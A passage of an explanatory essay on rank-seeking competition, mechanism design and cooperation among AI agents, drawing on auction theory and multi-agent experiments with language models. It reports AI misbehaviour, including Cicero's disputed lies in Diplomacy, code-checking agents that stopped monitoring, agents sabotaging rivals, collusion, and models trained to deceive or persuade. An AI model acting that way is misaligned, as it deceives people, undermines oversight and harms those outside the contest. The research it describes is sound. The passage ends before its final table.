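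The scoring may explain much of the increase. Two teammates add 6 points to their team's score if both cooperate but only 5 if one defects, so an agent that cares only about its team's rank should cooperate with teammates. Tonini and Galke found that the extra cooperation came mainly from games between teammates. Agents also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they knew which team the other player belonged to. In that round, Qwen3 cooperated 39 per cent of the time in the combined version and 27 per cent without teams, but with five tournaments per version, the margins of error overlap.

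Rivalry between groups therefore seems able to increase cooperation within them, but that cooperation doesn't necessarily help anyone else. A company's customers may get better service when its employees work together to beat a competitor, but soldiers who cooperate well may only fight more effectively.

### When the way to win is to serve others

The ferry contest stopped helping the islanders once one company had won, and the harm after a win can soon outweigh the earlier gain. Suppose one of the two firms that care only about rank runs out of money after a month of selling at zero. Customers gain 4,000 more that month than they would from two self-interested firms. The survivor then raises the price to 60, the most profitable level for a single firm. Customers now gain 1,400 a month less than they would from two self-interested firms, so within three months they have lost more than they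 gained from the price war. If profits are counted along with customers' gains, one month of monopoly is enough to cancel the benefit.

Aiming to outrank rivals can thus serve outsiders better than pursuing self-interest does, but only when competitors win by serving those outsiders and cannot sabotage or remove one another.

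## Designing rules for players who want to win

Whether competitors can win only by serving outsiders depends largely on the rules. A mechanism is a set of rules, payments or institutions designed so that players pursuing their own aims bring about a chosen result. The employer designed one by offering a prize that led two self-interested salespeople to put in the right amount of effort. Rules can therefore produce collective welfare even if none of the players is aiming for it.

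In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility, the central concept of mechanism design. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each player does best by following its rules honestly when the others do too. The designer may have a goal other than welfare. The Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* lists profit, fairness and a sound environment as alternatives.

### Making honesty pay

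Suppose a city is selling one licence, which is worth 10 to one company and 6 to another. The city wants the licence to go to the company that values it most, but doesn't know which one that is. If the city asks them, both will exaggerate. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If both companies bid what the licence is worth to them, the first wins, pays 6 and gains 4.

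A self-interested company can't do better than bid honestly, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the second company bids 8 instead of 6, the result changes only when the best rival bid is between 6 and 8, and the company then pays more than the licence is worth to it. If it bids 4, the result changes only when the best rival bid is between 4 and 6, and it then loses a licence it could have bought for less than its value.

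The winner's payment of 6 equals the loss its participation causes the other company, which would otherwise have had the licence. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this principle to any group decision. It selects the option with the highest total reported value and charges each player for the loss that player's participation causes the others.

For example, three neighbours must choose a site for a bus stop. The northern site is worth 30 to Ann, and the southern site is worth 20 to Bob and 15 to Carla. The southern site wins by 35 to 30. Without Bob, the northern site would have won and the other two would have had 30 between them instead of 15, so Bob pays the difference, 15. By the same reasoning, Carla pays 10. Ann pays nothing, because her participation doesn't change the result.

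Bob's payoff is 5, which is the total value of the decision (35) minus what the others could have had without him (30). He can't influence the second number, so he can raise his own payoff only by raising the total. This is true of every player under VCG, so a purely selfish player has the same reason to report honestly as someone who cares about everybody equally.

VCG has weaknesses even when all the players are self-interested. Suppose the northern site is worth 50 to Ann, so it ought to win. If Bob and Carla each claim that the southern site is worth 60, the southern site wins and neither of them pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough. The payments also have to leave the group, since returning them to the neighbours could change what each of them wants to report. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) describes a more general limit that Hurwicz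 proved. In a finite group, no incentive-compatible mechanism can guarantee, for every possible set of preferences, both that trade makes nobody worse off and that it leaves no Pareto improvement unmade.

### Bidders who care about rank

The case for honest bidding depends on a loser not caring how much the winner gains. Suppose the company with a value of 6 knows that its rival will bid 10. It can bid 9 and still lose at no cost to itself, but this cuts the winner's profit from 4 to 1. Any rank weight above zero makes this worthwhile. The total stays the same, because the city receives the 3 that the winner loses.

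The winner may retaliate if it also cares about rank. By bidding just under 9, it gives up a profit of 1 but makes its rival pay almost 9 for a licence worth 6. This is attractive if its rank weight is above one third. *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions* (Nishimura, Cason and colleagues, 2007) predicts that when bidders know one another's values, the lower-value bidder will bid too much and the higher-value bidder too little.

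Something similar may happen in sales of radio spectrum to phone companies, which keep competing afterwards. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes a 2020 Israeli auction in which the Cellcom group paid 30 per cent more than a rival for an inferior bundle. Its chief executive wrote, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Cellcom argued in court that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding, but lost.

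A bidder who doesn't know her rival's value takes a risk by overbidding. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) calculates how much she should overbid. (Economists call such bidders spiteful, but usually model them with a rank weight, β.) If the rival bids honestly and his value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a bidder with β = 1 should bid halfway between her own value and 10. With a value of 6, she bids 8. One time in five, the rival's value is between 6 and 8, and she wins by mistake. If his value is 7, she pays 7 for something worth 6 to her, and the total value falls from 7 to 6.

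These mistakes disappear if both bidders are equally spiteful. Morgan and his co-authors show that both then raise their bids by the same formula, so the bidder with the higher value still wins. With β = 1, a bidder with a value of 6 bids about 7.3 and one with a value of 5 bids about 6.7, so the winner pays more than the item is worth to either of them. On average, the price rises from 3.3 to 5.6 and the bidders' combined profit falls from 3.3 to 1.1, but the total, including the seller's revenue, is unchanged.

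Spite among bidders can benefit the seller. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham find that even slight spite makes a second-price auction raise more money than a first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids. The two raise the same amount only if all bidders are self-interested or all care only about their rivals' losses.

Bidders in laboratory auctions bid more than self-interest predicts. According to Morgan and colleagues, people in one two-bidder, first-price experiment bid about two thirds of their values instead of half. The model predicts two thirds when β = 1, but such a strong desire to outrank others is hard to reconcile with how often people cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Risk aversion would explain those bids equally well, but it can't explain the overbidding that also occurs in second-price auctions. Morgan and colleagues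 suggest checking whether people overbid less against computers, as they should if spite is the cause.

Spite harms welfare most when bidders differ in how spiteful they are. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, give an example of a first-price auction in which one bidder has a value of 9 and a rank weight of 0.1, and the other a value of 7 and a rank weight of 0.7. The first bids 4.6 and the second 5.3, so the item goes to the more spiteful bidder instead of the one who values it more. People do seem to differ in how spiteful they are. Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* reports an auction experiment in which spite tended to be all or nothing, and 70 per cent of participants were consistent in how kind or spiteful they were.

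### Auctions that leave no room for spite

Aradhye and his co-authors looked for auction rules under which a losing bidder can't hurt the winner. They assumed that companies harm rivals only when doing so is free, since shareholders rarely accept a loss just to inflict a larger one. They also required that honest bidders never lose money. Only one kind of single-item auction meets these conditions. The seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each a price set in advance, and the first to accept gets the item. Losers can't push up the price because no bid affects it.

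Such an auction can miss the bidder who values the item most, since someone earlier in the order may accept first. Aradhye and colleagues prove that if the designer also requires that no loser outbids the winner, or that the rules treat all bidders alike, the only mechanism left is one that never sells.

A designer who accepts occasional mistakes can still do quite well. Suppose two bidders' values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The seller offers the item to the first bidder for 5 and, if she refuses, gives it to the second for free. The item goes to someone who values it at 6.25 on average, compared with 6.67 in an honest second-price auction.

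But this only prevents spite that costs the bidder nothing. A first bidder with β = 1 would accept the offer whatever the item was worth to her, because refusing would give her rival an average gain of 5. The winner's average value then falls to 5, the same as if the seller had picked the winner at random. Another approach is to compensate the losers. In Tang and Sandholm's *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (2012), the auction sometimes pays bidders when the item goes to somebody else.

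### When a rival's victory is itself a harm

Even a company that cares only about its own profit may want a rival to lose if winning could give the rival power over the company. Suppose three firms want a device that would let its owner control the others. The owner would gain 10 and each of the other two would lose 8, so collective welfare is highest if nobody gets it.

In an ordinary auction, each firm gets the device, worth 10, if it wins and loses 8 if a rival wins, so it is willing to pay up to 18. One firm gets the device for 18, and all three end up 8 worse off than before the sale.

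Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, show that the seller can do even better by keeping the device. It demands almost 8 from each firm and threatens that if a firm refuses, one of its rivals will get the device, so all three pay. Under VCG, the firms would report their expected losses as well as their gains. The device would stay unsold, and each firm would pay 2, because without its reported loss, a sale would have given the other two a combined gain of 2.

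| | Owner of the device | Seller's revenue | Each firm's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | One firm | 18 | −8 | −6 |
| Seller who makes threats | Seller | 24 | −8 | 0 |
| VCG | Seller | 6 | −2 | 0 |

The seller's threats thus lead to the best total, but the firms are no better off than in the auction. Jehiel and his co-authors compare this strategy to Ukraine's after the Soviet Union broke up and left it with a large nuclear arsenal. The United States and Russia had no use for the old weapons but feared that other countries would acquire them. When Ukraine agreed to disarm, the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling weapons in 1994, and Russia reportedly cancelled debts of around $900 million.

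The result is less reliable when the seller doesn't know how much harm each buyer would do to others. The seller can't infer this harm from what a buyer is willing to pay, so a seller who wants revenue has to rely on the average expected harm. Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller may then sell to a dangerous buyer even though the sale lowers total welfare.

Any contest for control over other people has this structure. A firm with no use for the device would still bid up to 8 to keep it from a rival, so a high price may reflect fear more than benefit. If the harm fell on outsiders who couldn't bid, no firm would have reason to consider it, and the device would sell for 10.

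### Decisions without payments

Many group decisions don't allow payments, so groups usually vote instead. Suppose 40 voters rank three options in the order A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 25 rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins with 40 votes. But if C's supporters vote for B instead, B wins with 60 votes, a result they prefer to A winning.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is almost unavoidable when a rule selects one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. The only exception is a dictatorial rule, under which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

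The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply that a society needs a dictator, or that strategic voting is common or harmful. In the example, strategic voting arguably improved the result, since 60 of the 100 voters prefer B to A. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, or when preferences have a known structure. For example, if five colleagues each name their ideal office temperature and the thermostat is set to the middle value, someone who wants 25 degrees gains nothing by asking for 40. The theorem doesn't apply to VCG either, because VCG assumes that everyone prefers to pay less.

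In a majority vote between two options, people can vote honestly even if they want to rank above others, because they can count their rivals' losses when deciding which option they prefer. But the result then reflects hostility as well as need. A neighbour who votes against a bus stop only because it would help someone he dislikes has as much influence as one who needs the bus.

### Incentives can cost more than they bring in

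Designers often reward cooperation or punish defection, but doing either uses resources. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) simulated 50 players in a prisoner's dilemma who tended to copy more successful players. In one version, some players gave up part of their own payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced higher welfare. When each punishment took more from defectors but the punisher gave up the same amount, welfare typically fell.

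In another version, an outside institution provided the incentives. Rewards and punishments of equal strength and cost produced the same amount of cooperation, but rewards raised welfare above zero under a much wider range of conditions. A reward that costs 1 and gives a player 1 leaves total welfare unchanged, while a punishment that costs 1 and takes 1 from a player lowers it by 2.

The strongest incentives often did not produce the highest welfare. When only 70 per cent of the money spent on rewards reached the players, welfare was highest with a reward that made about half of them cooperate. When each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from a defector, welfare was highest at about 80 per cent cooperation. Stronger incentives could bring cooperation close to 100 per cent in both cases, but the extra cooperation was worth less than it cost.

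Han and colleagues treat whatever a defector loses as a loss to society. A monetary fine would do less damage, since somebody else could spend the money. Even so, a designer who measures only cooperation can make everyone poorer without noticing.

### Who enforces the rules

All these mechanisms assume that players choose among the moves the rules allow. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasts this "legal" game with the true game, which also includes illegal moves. He argues that an equilibrium rules out gains only from legal deviations, in reply to some economists who say it enforces itself because no player can gain by deviating. For example, a bidder with no reason to change its bid may still gain by bribing the auctioneer.

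The people who run a mechanism can cheat too. Porter and Shoham's *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions* analyses a seller who secretly reads the bids in a second-price auction and adds a false one. In the licence example, a false bid of 9 would make the winner pay 3 more, as the spiteful rival's bid did. Contracts and mediators, which researchers have tested on AI agents, also depend on someone to carry out their terms.

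Any remedy has to keep working after somebody has won, because the winner may be strong enough to change or ignore the rules, as the ferry company was when it owned the pier.

One remedy is to spread enforcement among several people. Suppose the law requires the company that owns the pier to admit other ferries. The company would earn 210 a day by obeying and 780 by shutting out its rivals, so it gains 570 a day by breaking the law. If each inspector can enforce the law alone but would ignore the violation for 200 a day, the company can profitably bribe two inspectors but not three.

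Hurwicz addresses the worry that each guard needs another guard, and so on forever. Three guards can watch one another in a circle, or voters can watch the officials who watch everyone else. He also believes that some officials are honest. The circle works only if the guards do their job, and many of the code-checking agents in Cahyono's experiment stopped doing theirs. Guards who depend on the winner for pay or information are no more reliable.

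A second remedy is to offer prizes that don't add power. The island could give the best ferry company a five-year contract and keep the pier publicly owned. A medal might satisfy a company that only wants to come first, but not one that wants control. Money is riskier because it can buy influence. Han and colleagues propose studying the windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Someone would still need the power to enforce that promise against the winner.

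Repeated contests are a third remedy, because winners who behave badly risk losing later ones. Suppose an office is worth 10 per term and an official who behaves well has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it at each election. Behaving well is then worth 50 in total (10/0.2). An official who abuses the office for an extra 30 and loses the next election gets only 40. Hurwicz uses the same logic to argue that voters can keep even self-interested officials honest. Myerson adds that only large future rewards will deter high officials from abusing power, and that these officials must trust their leader to deliver them.

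The calculation changes if the official can cancel elections. If cancelling them raises the chance of staying in office to 95 per cent per term, the office is worth 200 (10/0.05), four times its value to an official who behaves well. Future elections therefore restrain a winner only if someone else can ensure they take place.

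## Building AI agents that cooperate

Rules don't restrain a player who wants to win unless someone enforces them. Developers of AI systems can also influence what their systems aim for, so they could build agents that don't aim to outrank anyone. Or they could leave the agents' aims alone, teach the agents the skills needed to reach agreements, and create institutions that make sure the agreements are kept.

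### The cooperative AI programme

Dafoe and colleagues mainly took the second course when they proposed cooperative AI as a field. They define it as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and they take each agent's basic preferences as given. Changing those preferences is part of AI alignment, which aims to make a system want what its user intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine working for her, whereas cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems, between parties whose interests all count.

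The programme's four parts are understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose a self-driving car is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind it. It could let them pass, but one of them might take the space. To solve this, the cars must understand each other's goals and communicate an offer, and the passing cars must commit to leaving the space alone. An institution, such as a booking system, would save them from negotiating every time.

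These skills can also help an agent dominate others. An agent can use its understanding of rivals to exploit them, and its ability to commit to promises to make credible threats, as an extortioner does. Dafoe and colleagues list coercion and exclusion among the programme's possible downsides.

### Three ways for groups of agents to go wrong

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals fail to reach an outcome that would leave some of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when pricing agents keep prices high.

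The report illustrates miscoordination with two language models, one trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other to the left. Together they blocked the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Its example of conflict is a test in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even with the best of 15 models, the resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases.

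Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems improve, but conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing selfish goals. They doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much if self-interested companies build the agents independently. They are more hopeful about removing vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking from training. In earlier experiments, simple learning agents cooperated more when designed to avoid inequality or give more weight to future rewards.

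### Why obedient agents are not enough

Suppose every agent does exactly what its user wants. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, show that the users can still fare terribly. In their model, each person delegates all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play a game on the users' behalf. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe how well this works:

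- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its user's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- **Individual capability** is the share of the available payoff that an agent secures, measured from its worst possible reply to the others up to its best.
- **Collective alignment** compares each agent's preferences with the group's total welfare. It is 1 only if all the agents want the same thing.
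- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents improve on the worst equilibrium. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium gives an average of 1 point and the best outcome gives 3, so capable agents that reach an average of 2 through some agreement score 0.5.

A prisoner's dilemma with more extreme payoffs shows why the first two measures are not enough. Each player gets 100 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 101 and the other gets 0. Two perfectly aligned, perfectly capable agents both defect, so their users get 1 each instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs. They also prove that the loss can be nearly total even when collective alignment is close to 1, if the agents lack the collective capability to escape a bad equilibrium.

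Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the users' loss. The bound falls as agents become better aligned with their users, more capable, and better at working together. Collective alignment separately limits how far the best available outcome can fall short of giving every user a favourite result. But even perfect agents may not maximise the users' total payoff. If one agent represents its user's preferences faithfully but on a scale ten times too large, the group will favour that user. This is the earlier problem of comparing payoffs in different currencies.

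The measures also show the effect of aiming for rank. The table applies the formulas from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments to the usual prisoner's dilemma and to the investing game, in which self-interested players both invest and rank-seekers both hold back.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Investing game |
|---|---|---|
| Collective alignment of two self-interested agents | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Collective alignment of two agents with β = 1 | 0 | 0 |
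| Individual alignment of an agent with β = 1 and a self-interested user | 0.80 | 0.35 |

An agent that cares only about its lead over other players is quite well aligned with a self-interested user in the prisoner's dilemma, because both most want to defect while the other player cooperates. In the investing game, the same agent serves that user badly. A developer who tested agents only in games like the prisoner's dilemma could easily miss that an agent cares only about its lead.

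### Testing four institutions on language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether institutions can make selfish agents cooperate. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash, counted once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

The models played four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Both would do well if they named $5, but each wants to undercut the other,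 and this reasoning leads them down to $2.

Without any mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated at all often. It did so in about half its decisions, though in only about a fifth in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
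- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator move for them. Its plan is public, and its moves depend on who else has delegated. It might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

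For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which to use. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens when models that earn more than average keep gaining users from the rest.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
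|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, though their margins of error overlap. The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude got 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. Contracts would therefore score lower on a measure of welfare based on the worst-off player than they do on the average.

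Cooperation fell most when partners changed. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, so a good reputation brought no reward. Giving the models more information reduced cooperation slightly further. People seem to behave differently, since an earlier experiment found that they gave more when the reward would come from third parties than from the person they had helped.

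The poor result for reputation is surprising because, in theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, players can reach those payoffs in equilibrium under repetition, fuller reputation, mediation or contracts. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach.

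Better reasoning may not make models more cooperative without such mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less and free-ride more. In Tewolde and colleagues' own results, however, Gemini without reasoning and the small Qwen model also defected. They suggest as an explanation that developers may now train even these models on text produced by reasoning models.

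### If the agents wanted to outrank each other

All these agents were self-interested. When Tewolde and colleagues classified the reasons models gave for their moves, competitiveness almost never appeared. If the agents aimed to outrank each other, the results would change, by different amounts for different mechanisms.

In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player 0. If players punish a defection by defecting forever, a player with rank weight β will keep cooperating only if the probability of another round is at least (1 + 2β)/(2 + β). The experiment set this probability at 80 per cent, so repetition supports cooperation up to β = 0.5.

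Mediation can work even when players have stronger rank aims. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for any player who delegates alone. A player who refuses to delegate can't exploit one who does, so the choice is between 2 points each and 1 point each. Any player with β below 1 prefers 2 points each.

A contract that makes a defector pay the other player a fine can be stronger still. Cooperation is the better choice, whatever the other player does, if the fine is above (1 + 2β)/(1 + β). This threshold is 1 point for a self-interested player (β = 0) and only 1.5 for one who cares only about the lead (β = 1), because each point paid to a rival reduces the lead by two.

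A rank-seeking player (β = 1) is hard to persuade to sign the contract. The players tie whether they both cooperate or both defect, so such a player gains nothing by signing. If the other player often cooperates without a contract, as GPT-4o does, the rank-seeker would rather stay unbound and exploit it. The theorem does not solve this problem, because no deal can satisfy two rank-seekers.

### Evolving a constitution

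Another approach is to give every agent in a group the same written principles, often called a constitution. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation where two teams of three agents gathered materials for building projects over 40 turns. After every ten turns, the program eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could save itself by working harder or by sabotaging others.

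The researchers scored each society as 0.5 times its productivity (the share of projects completed) plus 0.3 times the share of agents surviving, minus 0.2 times a measure of conflict. Four of the six agents always had to be eliminated, so the highest possible score was 0.6. The researchers compared three fixed constitutions with one they evolved over 30 rounds by having a language model revise the rules and keeping versions that scored well.

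| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Aggressive actions | Social actions, such as messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 0 | 26% | 34% | 10% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.25 | 30% | 0% | 62% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.33 | 51% | 1% | 55% |
| Evolved | 0.56 | 91% | 0% | 1% |

The agents wiped one another out under the competitive constitution. Telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest ended the violence, but they spent most of their turns sending messages. The evolved constitution's first rule was to deposit needed materials immediately, and its last was to avoid aggression unless attacked. Its advantage over the helpful, harmless and honest version came entirely from productivity, because agents under that version had already stopped fighting but lacked a clear idea of what to do.

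Depositing materials quickly is also the best honest way to avoid elimination. Once the constitution ruled out sabotage, the pressure to outrank others led agents to do work that benefited everyone, as competition does with firms that can win only by serving customers. But the search selected constitutions by the group's score, and every agent in a society followed the same one. An agent that ignored the rules and attacked the leading contributors might have survived longer than those that obeyed.

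### A few hostile agents

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, connected 104 language-model agents in a network where each had about six neighbours, and had neighbours play five rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma. In one version, they instructed five of the agents to exploit trust, never forgive, and care as much as possible about outperforming others, and these five defected persistently.

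The cooperation rate fell from 95 to 83 per cent with GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, and from 78 to 65 per cent with GLM-4.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff was more than 30 per cent lower than it was without hostile agents.

Part of the fall comes from the hostile agents' own defections, which the rates include, and part from their neighbours, which had good reason to defect against them. But even if no ordinary agent ever cooperated with a hostile one, these two effects would have reduced GPT-5.5's rate only to about 86 per cent. Cooperation between ordinary agents must therefore have fallen too, from 95 per cent to about 92 or less. For GLM-4.7, the same calculation gives a fall from 78 per cent to about 72. The agents could tell their neighbours apart, yet playing hostile ones seems to have made them less cooperative with neighbours that had done nothing wrong.

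Chen and colleagues also had extremist agents spread alarm in a simulated financial crisis. With one extremist among 104 agents, opinion shifted by almost the same amount as with ten, about 2.8 points on a seven-point scale. This evidence is weaker because they compared opinions before and after the discussion but did not run the same discussion without extremists. Talk of a banking crisis might have alarmed the agents anyway.

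### When altruists do harm

*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) shows that adding altruists to a selfish population can reduce total welfare. The paper studies large populations in which everyone plays everyone else and chooses between two actions. Selfish players maximise their own payoffs, while altruists choose whichever action would raise total welfare, given what everyone else is currently doing.

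In their example, mutual cooperation pays 21 each, mutual defection 20 each, and one-sided defection 22 to the defector and 1 to the cooperator. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

18u² − 17u + 20

The average payoff per player is 20 when nobody cooperates and 21 when everybody does, but it drops to about 16 when 47 per cent cooperate. A cooperator who meets a defector loses 19 while the defector gains only 2, so cooperation is wasteful unless the other player also cooperates.

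Suppose 60 per cent of the population are altruists who all cooperate, while the selfish 40 per cent defect. The average payoff is 16.3, lower than the 20 everyone would get if all defected. Yet no altruist has a reason to switch, because one more defector would lower the total further. The altruists get 13 each and the defectors 21.2, slightly more than if everyone had defected. The altruists would have to make up more than 94 per cent of the population for their cooperation to raise the average above 20.

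Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can do this kind of harm only if there are enough of them and the welfare curve is convex, meaning that each additional cooperator adds more (or subtracts less) than the one before. In a prisoner's dilemma, the curve is convex when the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to more than the two payoffs from one-sided defection. Here the sums are 41 and 23, so the curve is convex. In the usual prisoner's dilemma they are 4 and 5, so altruists always raise the total. The danger is greatest where cooperation achieves little unless nearly everyone takes part. In those cases, an agent that cooperates only with cooperators does more good than one that always cooperates.

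### Would dominance-seeking agents take over?

Cooperative agents may not last in a competitive market. If an agent that exploits others earns more for its user, users will switch to it and developers will build more like it. This is the main objection to changing agents' aims, and Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark gives it some support. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and cut the gains from cooperation from 7 to 2 per cent of the maximum possible. Tewolde and colleagues add that training or prompting models to be kind works only if every developer or user chooses to do it.

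One way to sustain cooperation is to change what selection rewards. When games were repeated or allowed mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably earned the most, so selection raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent. Selection destroys cooperation in an unregulated game, but it can protect cooperation under suitable rules, at least among self-interested agents.

Retaliation offers some protection even against agents that try to dominate. In a typical pair from the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the ordinary agent cooperates once, is exploited, and defects for the remaining four rounds. The hostile agent beats its neighbour by 9 points to 4, but two ordinary agents that keep cooperating get 15 each. If every agent played every other and ordinary agents always behaved this way, ordinary agents would average more points than hostile ones as long as hostile agents made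 up less than six sevenths of the population.

This protection disappears if victims can't recognise who exploited them. A hostile agent that meets a new, trusting partner in each of five rounds gets 25 points. Reputation is meant to prevent this, but language models used it worse than any other mechanism. Mediators and contracts could prevent it instead, but only if hostile agents can't refuse them and someone enforces the terms.

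How users judge success also matters. The hostile agent's 9 points are a poor result if users look at total earnings, but it wins every encounter. Friendly rivals would do better than ordinary cooperators if users looked at who won each encounter. But where only one company can survive, its owner has good reason to prefer an agent that beats its rival by 9 to 4 over one that ties at 15.

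## How AI systems behave when trained or told to win

An owner who wants an agent to beat its rivals can reward it for winning during training or tell it to win. The effect on other people depends largely on whether the resulting drive to win extends beyond the contest. A ruthless chess program harms nobody, but an equally ruthless agent used in a shop or an election campaign could harm people who never chose to compete.

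### Skills that leave the game

Training on contests improves abilities that are useful elsewhere. In the SPIRAL experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models against themselves on three small games and looked for habits of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through possible cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, presumably because fewer problems call for it.

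A model's reasoning seems to improve more when its opponent is equally strong. When a model trained against a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning stopped improving once it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate, so the win rate stayed near half and the model had to keep learning. A model that already had extensive reasoning training gained much less, rising from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent on the reasoning tests.

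The trained models also did better at games they had never practised. In one called Truth and Deception, a model's win rate against a version of Google's Gemini rose from about 50 to 84 per cent. Skill at misleading opponents, or at detecting their deception, may therefore carry over to new games. But a test of skill can't show whether the model would use that skill against people who aren't its opponents.

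Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, raised an early version of this question. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so nothing binds them to their promises. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning algorithm and played at a human level. Meta said it had trained the system to be largely honest with other players. Peter Park and colleagues later disputed this, citing a game in which Cicero assured one player of its support after planning with another to attack. The rules of Diplomacy allow such lies, so the dispute was mostly about whether Meta had described Cicero accurately. Cicero could only play Diplomacy, so its conduct could not spread beyond the game.

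### Rewarding whatever persuades

Shops and elections involve an audience whose own interests are at stake. Competitors for an audience can do good by winning, but only if what persuades people is also good for them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when training rewards persuasion alone. (Their title refers to an essay that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.)

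In the experiment, two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each time, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version the majority had chosen. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

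The table shows the results of the second method on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50 per cent means no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were misleading.

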